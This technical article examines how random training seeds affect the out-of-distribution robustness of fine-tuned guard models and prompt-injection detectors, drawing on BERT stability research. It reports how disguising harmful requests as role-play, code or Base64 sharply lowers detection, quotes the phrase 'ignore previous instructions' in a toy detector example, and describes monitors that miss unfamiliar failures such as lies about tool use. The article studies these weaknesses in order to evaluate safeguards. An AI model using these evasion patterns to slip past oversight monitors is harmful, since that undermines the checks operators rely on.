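# Seed variance in the out-of-distribution robustness of fine-tuned safety classifiers

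## Guard models, random seeds and unfamiliar inputs

A guard model, or safety classifier, is a language model fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless. It checks the prompts sent to a larger AI system, the system's responses or both, and the application blocks or reports whatever it flags. Some guard models instead detect prompt injection, which is text written to override the operator's instructions to the system. Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained base model's weights using labelled examples. A number called the training seed determines the random choices made in this process. Repeating the same recipe (the same base model, data, settings and procedure) with a new seed produces a different set of weights, known as a checkpoint.

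Two such checkpoints usually score almost the same on the standard test set but may differ on unfamiliar text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the small language model DistilBERT five times to detect prompt injections, changing only the seed. On ordinary test data, the five detectors averaged 0.983 on F1, a summary score on which a perfect detector gets 1, and varied by less than 0.002 around that average. Shire and Kim also ran them on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all touching on topics such as security or system prompts. They used each detector's most lenient setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or above. One detector flagged 12.3% of the harmless prompts, and another flagged 38.8%. A developer who had trained only one of these detectors could hardly have told from its ordinary test score how many harmless prompts it would flag.

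### How guard models reach a verdict

In the first of two common designs, the base model is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and interprets each word using all the others. It condenses the text into a vector h, and a small added layer, the classification head, multiplies h by a weight matrix to get one number per class. A softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built LeanGuard on the 395-million-parameter encoder ModernBERT-large. Its three heads use the same vector to classify whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response refuses or complies. *GLiGuard* (2026) gives the encoder written definitions of the moderation tasks along with the text and gets all the verdicts from a single pass. Among prompt-injection detectors, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) lists ProtectAI's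 DeBERTa-based classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard family as released examples.

The other design uses a decoder, a model that generates text from left to right and writes its verdict as a word. Meta's Llama Guard established this design, and *TRACE* (2026) describes versions built on successive Llama models up to Llama 4. It also covers YuFeng-XGuard, an Alibaba family that adds a risk category and an explanation to the verdict. A decoder can still provide a numerical score, obtained by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. Some decoders write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict.

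Decoder guards usually have billions of parameters, and updating all of them takes a lot of computation. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W + c·BA, where c is a fixed scale and the rank r (the inner dimension of the product BA) is small. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) used rank 16 on models of about 400 million parameters, which left 8.1 million adapter weights to train. One of the two LoRA matrices starts from random values, as does any new classification head, so the seed affects both designs from the first training step.

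A guard model's architecture and output format can be chosen separately. Alderete and colleagues compared a decoder with a classification head to the same decoder writing its verdict, and average accuracy on familiar prompts differed by less than 0.7 points. Replacing the decoder with an encoder of equal size and matched pretraining raised accuracy by about four points.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

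Most guard models give each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags everything above a chosen threshold. Suppose a guard model sees 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 45/900 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80/125 = 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. Balanced accuracy, which is preferred in some guard-model papers, is the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts let through, (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875.

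F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. With 10 harmful prompts instead of 100, the same guard model at the same recall and FPR drops to a precision of 8/53 and an F1 of about 0.25. On a test set of only harmless prompts, FPR is the useful metric and F1 is not.

All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful prompts but raises more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. It still describes only the prompts in the test, so the DistilBERT detectors' AUROC of 0.997 applies only to their ordinary test set. Another common practice is to fix the FPR, say at 1%, and report the recall at the threshold that produces it.

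### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution inputs come from the same sources as a model's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from sources, topics, formats or attack types that the training data lacks. The same prompt can therefore be in-distribution for one guard model and OOD for another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) provides an example with LR-GUARD, a guard model that adds LoRA adapters to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. The version trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, reached an F1 of 83.7 (out of 100) on that collection's test set, while versions trained on two other safety datasets reached 70.4 and 69.3 on the same prompts.

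A new attack type is the most familiar kind of shift. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe plain-English requests in three ways, keeping the harmful intent the same. LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those wrapped in a role-play template, 20% of those wrapped in program code, and 12% of those encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

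A change of domain can hurt performance in a similar way. The DistilBERT detectors of Shire and Kim caught at least 99% of injections phrased for medicine, law or finance, but only 43.5% of those phrased for programming. Unfamiliar harmless text can also cause errors when it resembles an attack. Why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky is a sensible question to ask about a legal research tool, but a simple word-frequency detector that Shire and Kim trained on the same data gave that question a 0.717 probability of being an injection.

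Widely used guard models also lose accuracy on new prompts, despite training on a great deal of safety data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten released models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, many of them disguised as business or research requests. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it scored 56.2% on the public prompts.

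Roughly four in ten of the public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that seldom flags anything would lose much of its accuracy on the new prompts without getting any worse at spotting harm. LlamaGuard-3-8B is close to that case. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts across the whole test. The mix of prompts cannot explain Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point fall, because that model caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall. The fall is also well outside the margin of error, which is about eight points either way for 145 prompts. The model may have seen the public prompts during training, or the new ones may have been harder, since Young chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

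### Two meanings of "OOD detection"

It is hard for outsiders to tell what a released model was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations. They excluded seven kinds of failure from that data, including jailbreaks, lies about tool use, extreme sycophancy and insecure code. They set the threshold so that the models flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

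A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on. Its recall on the seven held-out kinds averaged 31.3% (Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar kind). Recall on the held-out kinds ranged from 82.7% for responses in which the assistant tries to control the user to zero for insecure code. A guard model can therefore perform very well on data like its training data and still miss most unsafe conversations of kinds its developers didn't anticipate.

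"OOD detection" can refer to this task, recognising harm in an unfamiliar input, or to recognising that an input is unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. Feng and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a conversation is safe and asking whether the monitor has seen anything like it before. A safety classifier's robustness concerns the first question, so seed variance in that robustness is variance in how well different checkpoints distinguish harmful from harmless inputs on new material.

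Detecting unfamiliar inputs can help a guard model, but it does not replace the classifier. Feng and colleagues added a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of the training conversations. Average recall on the seven held-out kinds rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, and to 39.2% with a second novelty signal, so the system still missed more than half. The detector also produced false positives on harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of these, while the combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut that to 7.6%, but this easy fix depends on knowing that Swahili is the problem.

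Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs are not comparable with scores for judging whether inputs are harmful. Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 96.1% for their own system at flagging unseen jailbreaks as unfamiliar, which is little guide to how it would compare with LlamaGuard's 12% on Base64. Seed effects on the two tasks are not comparable either. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski trained ten image classifiers that differed only in seed. Their ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.31 points, while the AUROC of one novelty detector built on them ranged over 50 points. This shows that stable test scores can hide unstable behaviour, but the study concerns novelty in images and does not estimate how much a guard model's verdicts vary with seed.

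### Training seeds, sampling seeds and the size of the test set

"Seed" has two meanings. A training seed fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the order of the examples, and so affects the model's weights. A sampling seed fixes the random choices that a finished model makes while generating text. An encoder with a classification head doesn't sample, and neither does a decoder at temperature 0, which always writes the most probable next word. At higher temperatures, a decoder draws words at random, so its verdict may change from one attempt to the next. When Na repeatedly sampled the reasoning of a decoder guard, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs.

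Randomness in training and randomness in sampling can affect scores at the same time. For each chat model and dataset, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies with different training seeds and scored how harmful their answers were at temperatures 0 and 0.7. At 0 the differences came from training alone, and at 0.7 the two kinds of randomness compounded. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed. The study didn't test classifiers, but the same design applies to them, because testing one checkpoint under many sampling seeds doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

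If k checkpoints from different training runs have scores x₁ to xₖ with mean x̄, their standard deviation is s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(k − 1)). When the runs differ only in training seed, s is the seed spread, which measures how far a single run's score typically is from the average. The standard error of the mean, s/√k, measures how precisely the k runs estimate that average, and it shrinks as k grows.

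The test set also adds error, because it holds a limited number of examples and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a proportion p measured on n independent examples, this item-sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so it is larger for small sets. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which reports on a 184-million-parameter safety classifier, warns against treating its results on sets of 50 and 94 prompts as conclusive.

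At a threshold of 0.5, the five DistilBERT detectors flagged an average of 46.1% of the 872 harmless prompts. The item-sampling error for one detector is therefore √(0.461 × 0.539/872), or about 1.7 points. The seed spread was 6.4 points, which makes the standard error of the five-run mean about 2.9 points. A developer with a single checkpoint could calculate the item-sampling error but not the seed spread. Using four times as many test prompts would halve the item-sampling error but leave the seed spread about the same.

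## How fine-tuning runs come to differ

A training seed fixes small random choices, but training magnifies their effects. The prompt-safety classifiers of Alderete and colleagues are a useful example because their paper lists what each seed controlled.

### Where chance enters a run

The first random choice sets the starting weights of a new classification head, before any training. The head in these classifiers has about a million weights, and the pretrained base model has 396 million.

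In a LoRA run, the matrix A is random and B starts at zero. Their product is therefore zero, so the adapted base model initially behaves exactly like the original, whatever the seed. But the seed still determines the directions in which training first moves it. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix, then the gradient for B is c·GAᵀ and the gradient for A is c·BᵀG, which is zero as long as B is zero. The first step therefore changes only B, and this changes the layer by c·ΔB·A, a matrix whose rows are all mixtures of the 16 random rows of A. With another seed, the layer starts moving in a different set of 16 directions, out of a thousand or more.

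Runs also differ in the order of their training examples. The software shuffles the 29,095 training prompts and works through them 16 at a time, which takes 1,818 updates. Each update uses only its own 16 prompts and starts from the weights left by the previous update, so an early difference affects everything after it. Many recipes also use dropout, which sets a randomly chosen share of the network's internal values (10% in the usual BERT recipe) to zero at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

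One design that Alderete and colleagues tested is a fully fine-tuned decoder that writes its verdict using the pretrained output layer. This design adds no random weights, so the order of the prompts is the main source of randomness. Accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across fifteen runs, compared with 0.9 across fifteen runs of the same decoder with a random head. That is too few runs to tell whether the two designs differ in spread, but there is no sign that removing the random head made the runs more alike.

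Runs can differ even when the seed is fixed. A graphics processor (GPU) computes long sums in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the processor rounds after every addition, the totals may differ in their last digits. Alderete and colleagues warn that their runs do not repeat exactly at a fixed seed for this reason, although one rerun of a fully fine-tuned encoder did reproduce every test probability. Switching the software to a deterministic mode removes this variation without slowing models of this size.

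Training can amplify tiny rounding errors into measurable differences in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for GPU rounding, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. They then changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, and got nearly as much variation. After three epochs (passes through the training data), one altered model differed from the original by 10.4 points of accuracy, though both finished at about 90%. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, also found large GPU effects, with a standard deviation of accuracy of 0.020 when seeds were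 fixed and 0.027 when they varied.

These were image models, and Summers and Dinneen trained theirs from random weights for 500 epochs. Fine-tuning starts from a good solution and takes far fewer steps, so a rounding error should grow less. I don't expect a fixed seed to be as useless for guard models as it was for these networks.

The other lesson, that the effects of different sources of randomness don't simply add, seems to hold more widely. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per setting for small language models. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Once the runs already differed because of one source, adding the second increased the spread only slightly, whereas independent, additive effects would have given √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105.

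A common software mistake is failing to apply the seed to every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffle, so all three runs of each recipe saw the examples in the same order. The paper calls its standard deviations a lower bound on the full seed spread. If the effects of these sources of randomness overlap as much as they seem to, the full spread is probably not much larger.

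The base model also has a pretraining seed, which explained 89.9% of the variance in one grid of runs in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). This seed doesn't vary between runs of the same recipe, because a recipe holds the base model fixed.

### The BERT experiments

Most of what researchers know about fine-tuning seeds comes from BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its large version 2,100 times on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks were recognising paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST). One seed set the initial weights of the classification head, which held only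 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and another set the order of the training data. They tried 25 seeds of each kind on each of the first three tasks and 15 of each kind on SST, running every combination, which gave 625 runs for each of the first three tasks and 225 for SST.

The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, on a scale of 100:

| Task | Training examples | Same head, order varies | Same order, head varies | Both vary |
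|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Dodge and colleagues correctly conclude that the two seeds contribute comparably, but each has little effect by itself. On RTE, fixing the head weights removes only about 9% of the variance, and fixing the order removes about 6%. Nearly all the rest depends on which head is paired with which order, or on chance that neither seed controlled, so a developer who finds a "good seed" has mostly found a lucky combination.

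Dodge and colleagues argue that some seeds are better than others because the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. This test overstates the evidence, since 25 seeds form 300 possible pairs and the most extreme pair will often have a small p-value by chance. Multiplying the p-values by the number of pairs leaves two of the eight comparisons significant, head weights on MRPC and data order on SST. Better evidence is that one set of head weights ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST, so head weights may have a small effect that carries over between tasks.

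Choosing the best of many runs raised BERT's RTE score to 77.3%, against 70.4% in earlier published work with the same model. Some of that gain is luck on a validation set of 277 examples. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) kept a separate test set and found that trying more seeds eventually lowered the chosen model's test score. They recommend trying five or ten seeds.

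Many of the runs on the three small tasks failed, scoring about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. These failures help explain how the tiny changes that a seed makes could lead to standard deviations of six to ten points. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to one missing line in BERT's optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates.

The optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Standard Adam corrects for this at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. BERT's version left the correction out, which makes each step too large by a factor of

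(1 − 0.9ᵗ)/√(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

The updates are about 3.2 times the intended size at the first step, 6.5 times at the tenth, 3.2 times at the hundredth and 1.3 times at the thousandth. Three epochs on RTE take only about 235 steps at the batch size Zhang and colleagues used, so the updates are still more than twice the intended size when training ends. Learning-rate warm-up offsets this error only in the first tenth of the run.

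Across 50 seeds without the correction, 48% of RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the variation on all four small tasks. It made no difference on MNLI, which has 392,000 training examples, presumably because most training happens after the error has faded.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the two-seed experiment on RTE with the corrected optimizer. One seed set the head weights, and the other set both data order and dropout. The two seeds again mattered about equally. Because dropout and data order shared a seed, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

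Their other remedy was to replace the pretrained weights in BERT's top few layers with random ones, on the theory that those layers had become too specialised for the pretraining task. Although this adds millions of random weights, it usually made the runs more alike. With 1,000 training examples from MNLI, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. Training longer had nearly the same effect, with an average accuracy of 67.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

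### Failed runs and ordinary variation

*On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) gives the clearest account of the failures. It defines a failed run as one whose final accuracy is no better than that of always choosing the most common label, and it tests two explanations that were popular at the time.

Forgetting what was learned in pretraining looks like a consequence of failed BERT fine-tuning, although one explanation treats it as the cause. Failed models did become worse at predicting missing words, but the damage was mostly in the top ten or so of 24 layers, and successful models showed a milder version of it. The stronger evidence is that the failed models had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving both labels equal odds on every example. A model that had replaced old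 knowledge with new would at least fit its training data.

The other explanation was that small datasets cause instability. Mosbach and colleagues cut the training sets of three tasks to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds on each task. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs on the reduced data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed and the variation returned almost to its original level. Small datasets had therefore caused instability mainly by reducing the number of training steps.

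Vanishing gradients distinguished failed runs from successful ones. The training signal travels back from the output through every layer, but in a failed run almost none of it reached the bottom layers, which stopped learning while the top layers kept changing. By the end of training, gradients in a successful run were nearly 100 times larger than in a failed one.

Mosbach and colleagues propose a simple, stable recipe that uses Adam with bias correction, a small learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵, rising over the first tenth of training and then falling to zero), and 20 epochs of training instead of three. Across 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 points to 1.8 on CoLA, from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC, and from 4.5 to 2.7 on RTE. The RTE figures understate the improvement. The average RTE score under the usual recipe was 50.9%, below the 53% that always guessing the most common label would achieve,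 so most of those runs must have failed with similar scores. Under the new recipe the average was 67.3%.

The remaining 2.7 points on RTE have a different source. Mosbach and colleagues found that successful runs fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached different solutions, whose accuracy on new examples still varied noticeably. Longer training didn't reduce accuracy, even at a training loss of 0.00001, so overfitting in the usual sense is not the cause.

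This second kind of variation is more worrying for guard models. A failed run scores no better than guessing on the ordinary test set, so a developer will spot it at once and can train again. None of Shire and Kim's five DistilBERT detectors had failed, yet their false alarms differed widely. Failures also occurred mainly in large models. Mosbach and colleagues saw none with the smaller version of BERT, which is larger than DistilBERT.

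### Newer models and larger training sets

Some fine-tuning runs still failed with the bias correction. ELECTRA, one of several successors to BERT that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with it, had a standard deviation of 20 points on CoLA. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found the same pattern in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, where they trained RoBERTa-large, another successor, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder sequel SuperGLUE. RTE appears in both collections with about 2,500 training examples each time, but the standard deviation was 0.47 points on the GLUE version and 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version.

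Failed runs probably caused the gap. Recall on the SuperGLUE version had a standard deviation of 38 points. Both figures would make sense if two of the five runs had collapsed, one answering "yes" to everything and the other "no". The learning rate was twice that used for the GLUE version, which may have caused the collapse, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Alderete and colleagues tested the learning rate on guard models. Their LoRA encoder had a seed spread of 1.99 points at the rate they chose in advance from earlier research. At a quarter of that rate, the spread was 0.65 points and average accuracy was higher. At five times the original rate, accuracy on the validation set fell to 68.0% and the spread rose to 11.8 points. A large seed spread is sometimes a sign that the training recipe needs tuning.

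More training data usually goes with a smaller spread between runs, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, the same encoder the guard model LeanGuard uses, to sort messages, for example by which department should handle them. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points with 564 training examples, 0.7 with 1,413 and 0.1 with 2,818.

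The first two of these figures come from only two runs each, too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. The last comes from four runs that all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, and some of that agreement looks like luck. The test covers seven kinds of task, and the four runs' standard deviations on the individual tasks ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 points. If those variations were independent, the standard deviation of the overall score would be about 0.8 points. The spread probably does shrink with more data here, but by less than a factor of 16.

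The guard models of Alderete and colleagues give a firmer answer, since they trained most designs with 15 seeds. This table shows the seed spread in accuracy, in points, at four stages of training:

| Model | 4,000 prompts | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with head, fully fine-tuned | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Encoder with head, LoRA | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Decoder with head, fully fine-tuned | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
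| Decoder with head, LoRA | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Three of the four models become much more consistent across seeds, but only after 12,000 prompts. Up to that point, their consistency barely improves or gets worse. The LoRA encoder, whose learning rate was badly chosen, never becomes much more consistent. Because the measurements are snapshots of the same runs, the number of training steps rises with the number of prompts. Given what Mosbach and colleagues found, the extra steps may account for much of the improvement.

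Comparisons between datasets are harder still to interpret. Across the 13 tasks of Zhou and colleagues, the correlation between training-set size and the standard deviation of accuracy was only −0.25. Bouscarrat, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2021), in *AMU-EURANOVA at CASE 2021 Task 1*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to extract details of protests from news reports, with 808 labelled reports in English, 33 in Spanish and 30 in Portuguese. Across 20 runs, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in English and 3.4 in both other languages. Scarce training data need not be the cause of this difference, because they set aside a fifth of the reports for testing. That leaves only six or seven test reports each in Spanish and Portuguese, so one changed answer moves the score a great deal.

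### Equal scores, different verdicts

Two runs can have the same accuracy but get different items wrong. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) points out that the standard deviation of accuracy can therefore be zero for models that make different predictions. When two checkpoints of a guard model disagree, one blocks a prompt that the other lets through.

Zhou and colleagues compared every pair of their five runs. On the GLUE version of RTE, accuracy hardly varied, yet two runs disagreed on 7.2% of items on average. Khan and Misri's four scores were nearly identical despite disagreement on 9.5% of decisions. Larger models also disagree across seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions.

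The two measures have a simple connection. Suppose that a share pᵢ of runs gets item i right. On a task with two possible answers, two randomly chosen runs disagree on that item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Call the average of this over all n items d. If each item flips independently of the others, the variance of accuracy is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², which equals d/2n. The standard deviation should then be √(d/2n). Four of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues used allow a check:

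| Task | Test items | Average disagreement | Expected standard deviation (points) | Observed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 872 | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Implication (RTE, GLUE version) | 277 | 7.2% | 1.14 | 0.47 |

The match is very close on the two large test sets and rough on the small ones, where five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. On familiar data, much of the difference between successful runs looks like independent coin flips on borderline items. These flips mostly cancel out in the overall accuracy, especially on larger test sets. For example, two QQP runs disagree on about 1,600 questions, but their accuracies differ by only about a tenth of a point or less.

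A developer with only one training run can get some idea of which items the model would answer differently under another seed. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared how often a model's answer to an item changes between seeds with how often it changes between steps of a single run. The two were strongly related, so items whose answers keep changing during training are likely to get a different answer if the developer retrains.

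Under the coin-flip picture, the spread between seeds cannot exceed the item-sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), because the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the average of the pᵢ. A larger spread means that the results on many items moved in the same direction together. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training variance about twice the sampling variance for runs that differed only in the random LoRA matrix and the data order, so their results must have differed systematically.

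The DistilBERT detectors' seed spread on harmless prompts was much larger, at nearly four times the item-sampling error. The variance was therefore about 14 times the maximum possible if each prompt's result varied independently between runs. Whole groups of harmless prompts must have crossed the threshold together in some runs and not in others.

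## Why runs that match on the test set diverge elsewhere

Training constrains a model's behaviour only on the kinds of input that its training data cover. On other inputs, many different behaviours are compatible with the same data, and the seed helps determine which one a run learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it could return many different models that all have nearly the lowest achievable error on data like the training data. This is harmless if those models also behave alike on the inputs that matter. If they don't, a developer can't choose between them using only the standard test set.

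Their simplest example has two unknowns. In a textbook model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case numbers then grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they determine this difference but not β or D individually. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. An infection with β = 0.7 and D = 2 and one with β = 0.3 and D = 10 both fit the early data perfectly. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is 4.5% for the shorter infection and 30% for the longer one. More precise early counts would not distinguish the two, because both infections produce the same early growth.

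A better-known reason models fail on new data is that the training data favors a flawed model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink was useful in the training data, the most accurate model had to use it, and retraining with another seed would most likely produce the same flaw. When the problem is underspecification, a sound model could score just as well as a flawed one, and some runs may find it. A failure that every seed shares therefore points to the data or the base model, while a failure that appears with only some seeds points to underspecification.

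### A trigger phrase and real intent

Consider a prompt-injection detector that uses only two features. Let x = 1 if the writer really intends to override the system's instructions, and x = −1 otherwise. Let t = 1 if the prompt contains a trigger phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and t = −1 otherwise. The detector computes

z = a·x + b·t + e,

where e is the effect of the rest of the wording, and flags the prompt if z is above zero. Now suppose that every attack in the training data contains the phrase and no harmless prompt does. Then t equals x on every example, the score is (a + b)·x + e, and only the sum of the two weights matters. A detector that relies entirely on intent (b = 0) fits these data exactly as well as one that relies entirely on the phrase (a = 0).

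On each training example, the gradient for a is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, times x. The gradient for b is the same derivative times t. Since t = x, the two gradients are equal and every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore increases the sum a + b until the detector fits the data, but leaves the difference a − b at its initial value, which the seed determines.

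Suppose training ends with a + b = 3, and e follows a standard normal distribution across prompts. When phrase and intent occur together, the detector is right with probability Φ(a + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When only one occurs, as when a security trainer quotes the phrase or an attacker avoids it, t = −x and the probability is Φ(a − b).

| Share of weight on intent | a − b | Accuracy, phrase and intent together | Accuracy, phrase and intent apart |
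|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.8 | 99.9% | 3.6% |
| 40% | −0.6 | 99.9% | 27.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 99.9% | 72.6% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 99.9% | 96.4% |

Two seeds that start with a − b at −0.6 and 0.6 produce detectors that score the same on the test set but 45 points apart on the unfamiliar prompts. If 1% of the test prompts broke the pattern, the two test scores would still differ by less than half a point.

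In real training data, some examples usually break the pattern. These push a − b in the right direction, but a few of them have little effect. The toy detector is also trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained base model may already represent one feature more clearly than the other, which would bias every run in the same direction.

D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of interchangeable features in genetics. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure from DNA can use any one variant from each cluster. They built 1,000 models that differed only in these choices. The models did about equally well on people from the mostly British population they were trained on, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

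### Language, images and speech

To look for the same problem in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrained them with new seeds and compared the results on stress sets, each built to probe one suspected weakness. For language, they pretrained BERT-large with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times per task. On the task of rating how similar two sentences are, all 100 fine-tuned models did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

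The stress set for this task measured gender stereotypes. For many professions, models rated how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. The correlation between the gap in these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. That range across seeds was about as wide as the one earlier research had found across entirely different types of model, 0.31 to 0.55.

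Some of this spread comes from the pretraining seeds, which would not vary between runs of one guard-model recipe. For each test, D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variance between the five pretrained copies with the variance among fine-tuning runs of the same copy. F was 9.66 for stereotypes in sentence similarity. With 20 runs per copy, this implies that about 30% of the variance came from pretraining and 70% from fine-tuning, so most of the spread would remain if every run started from the same base model.

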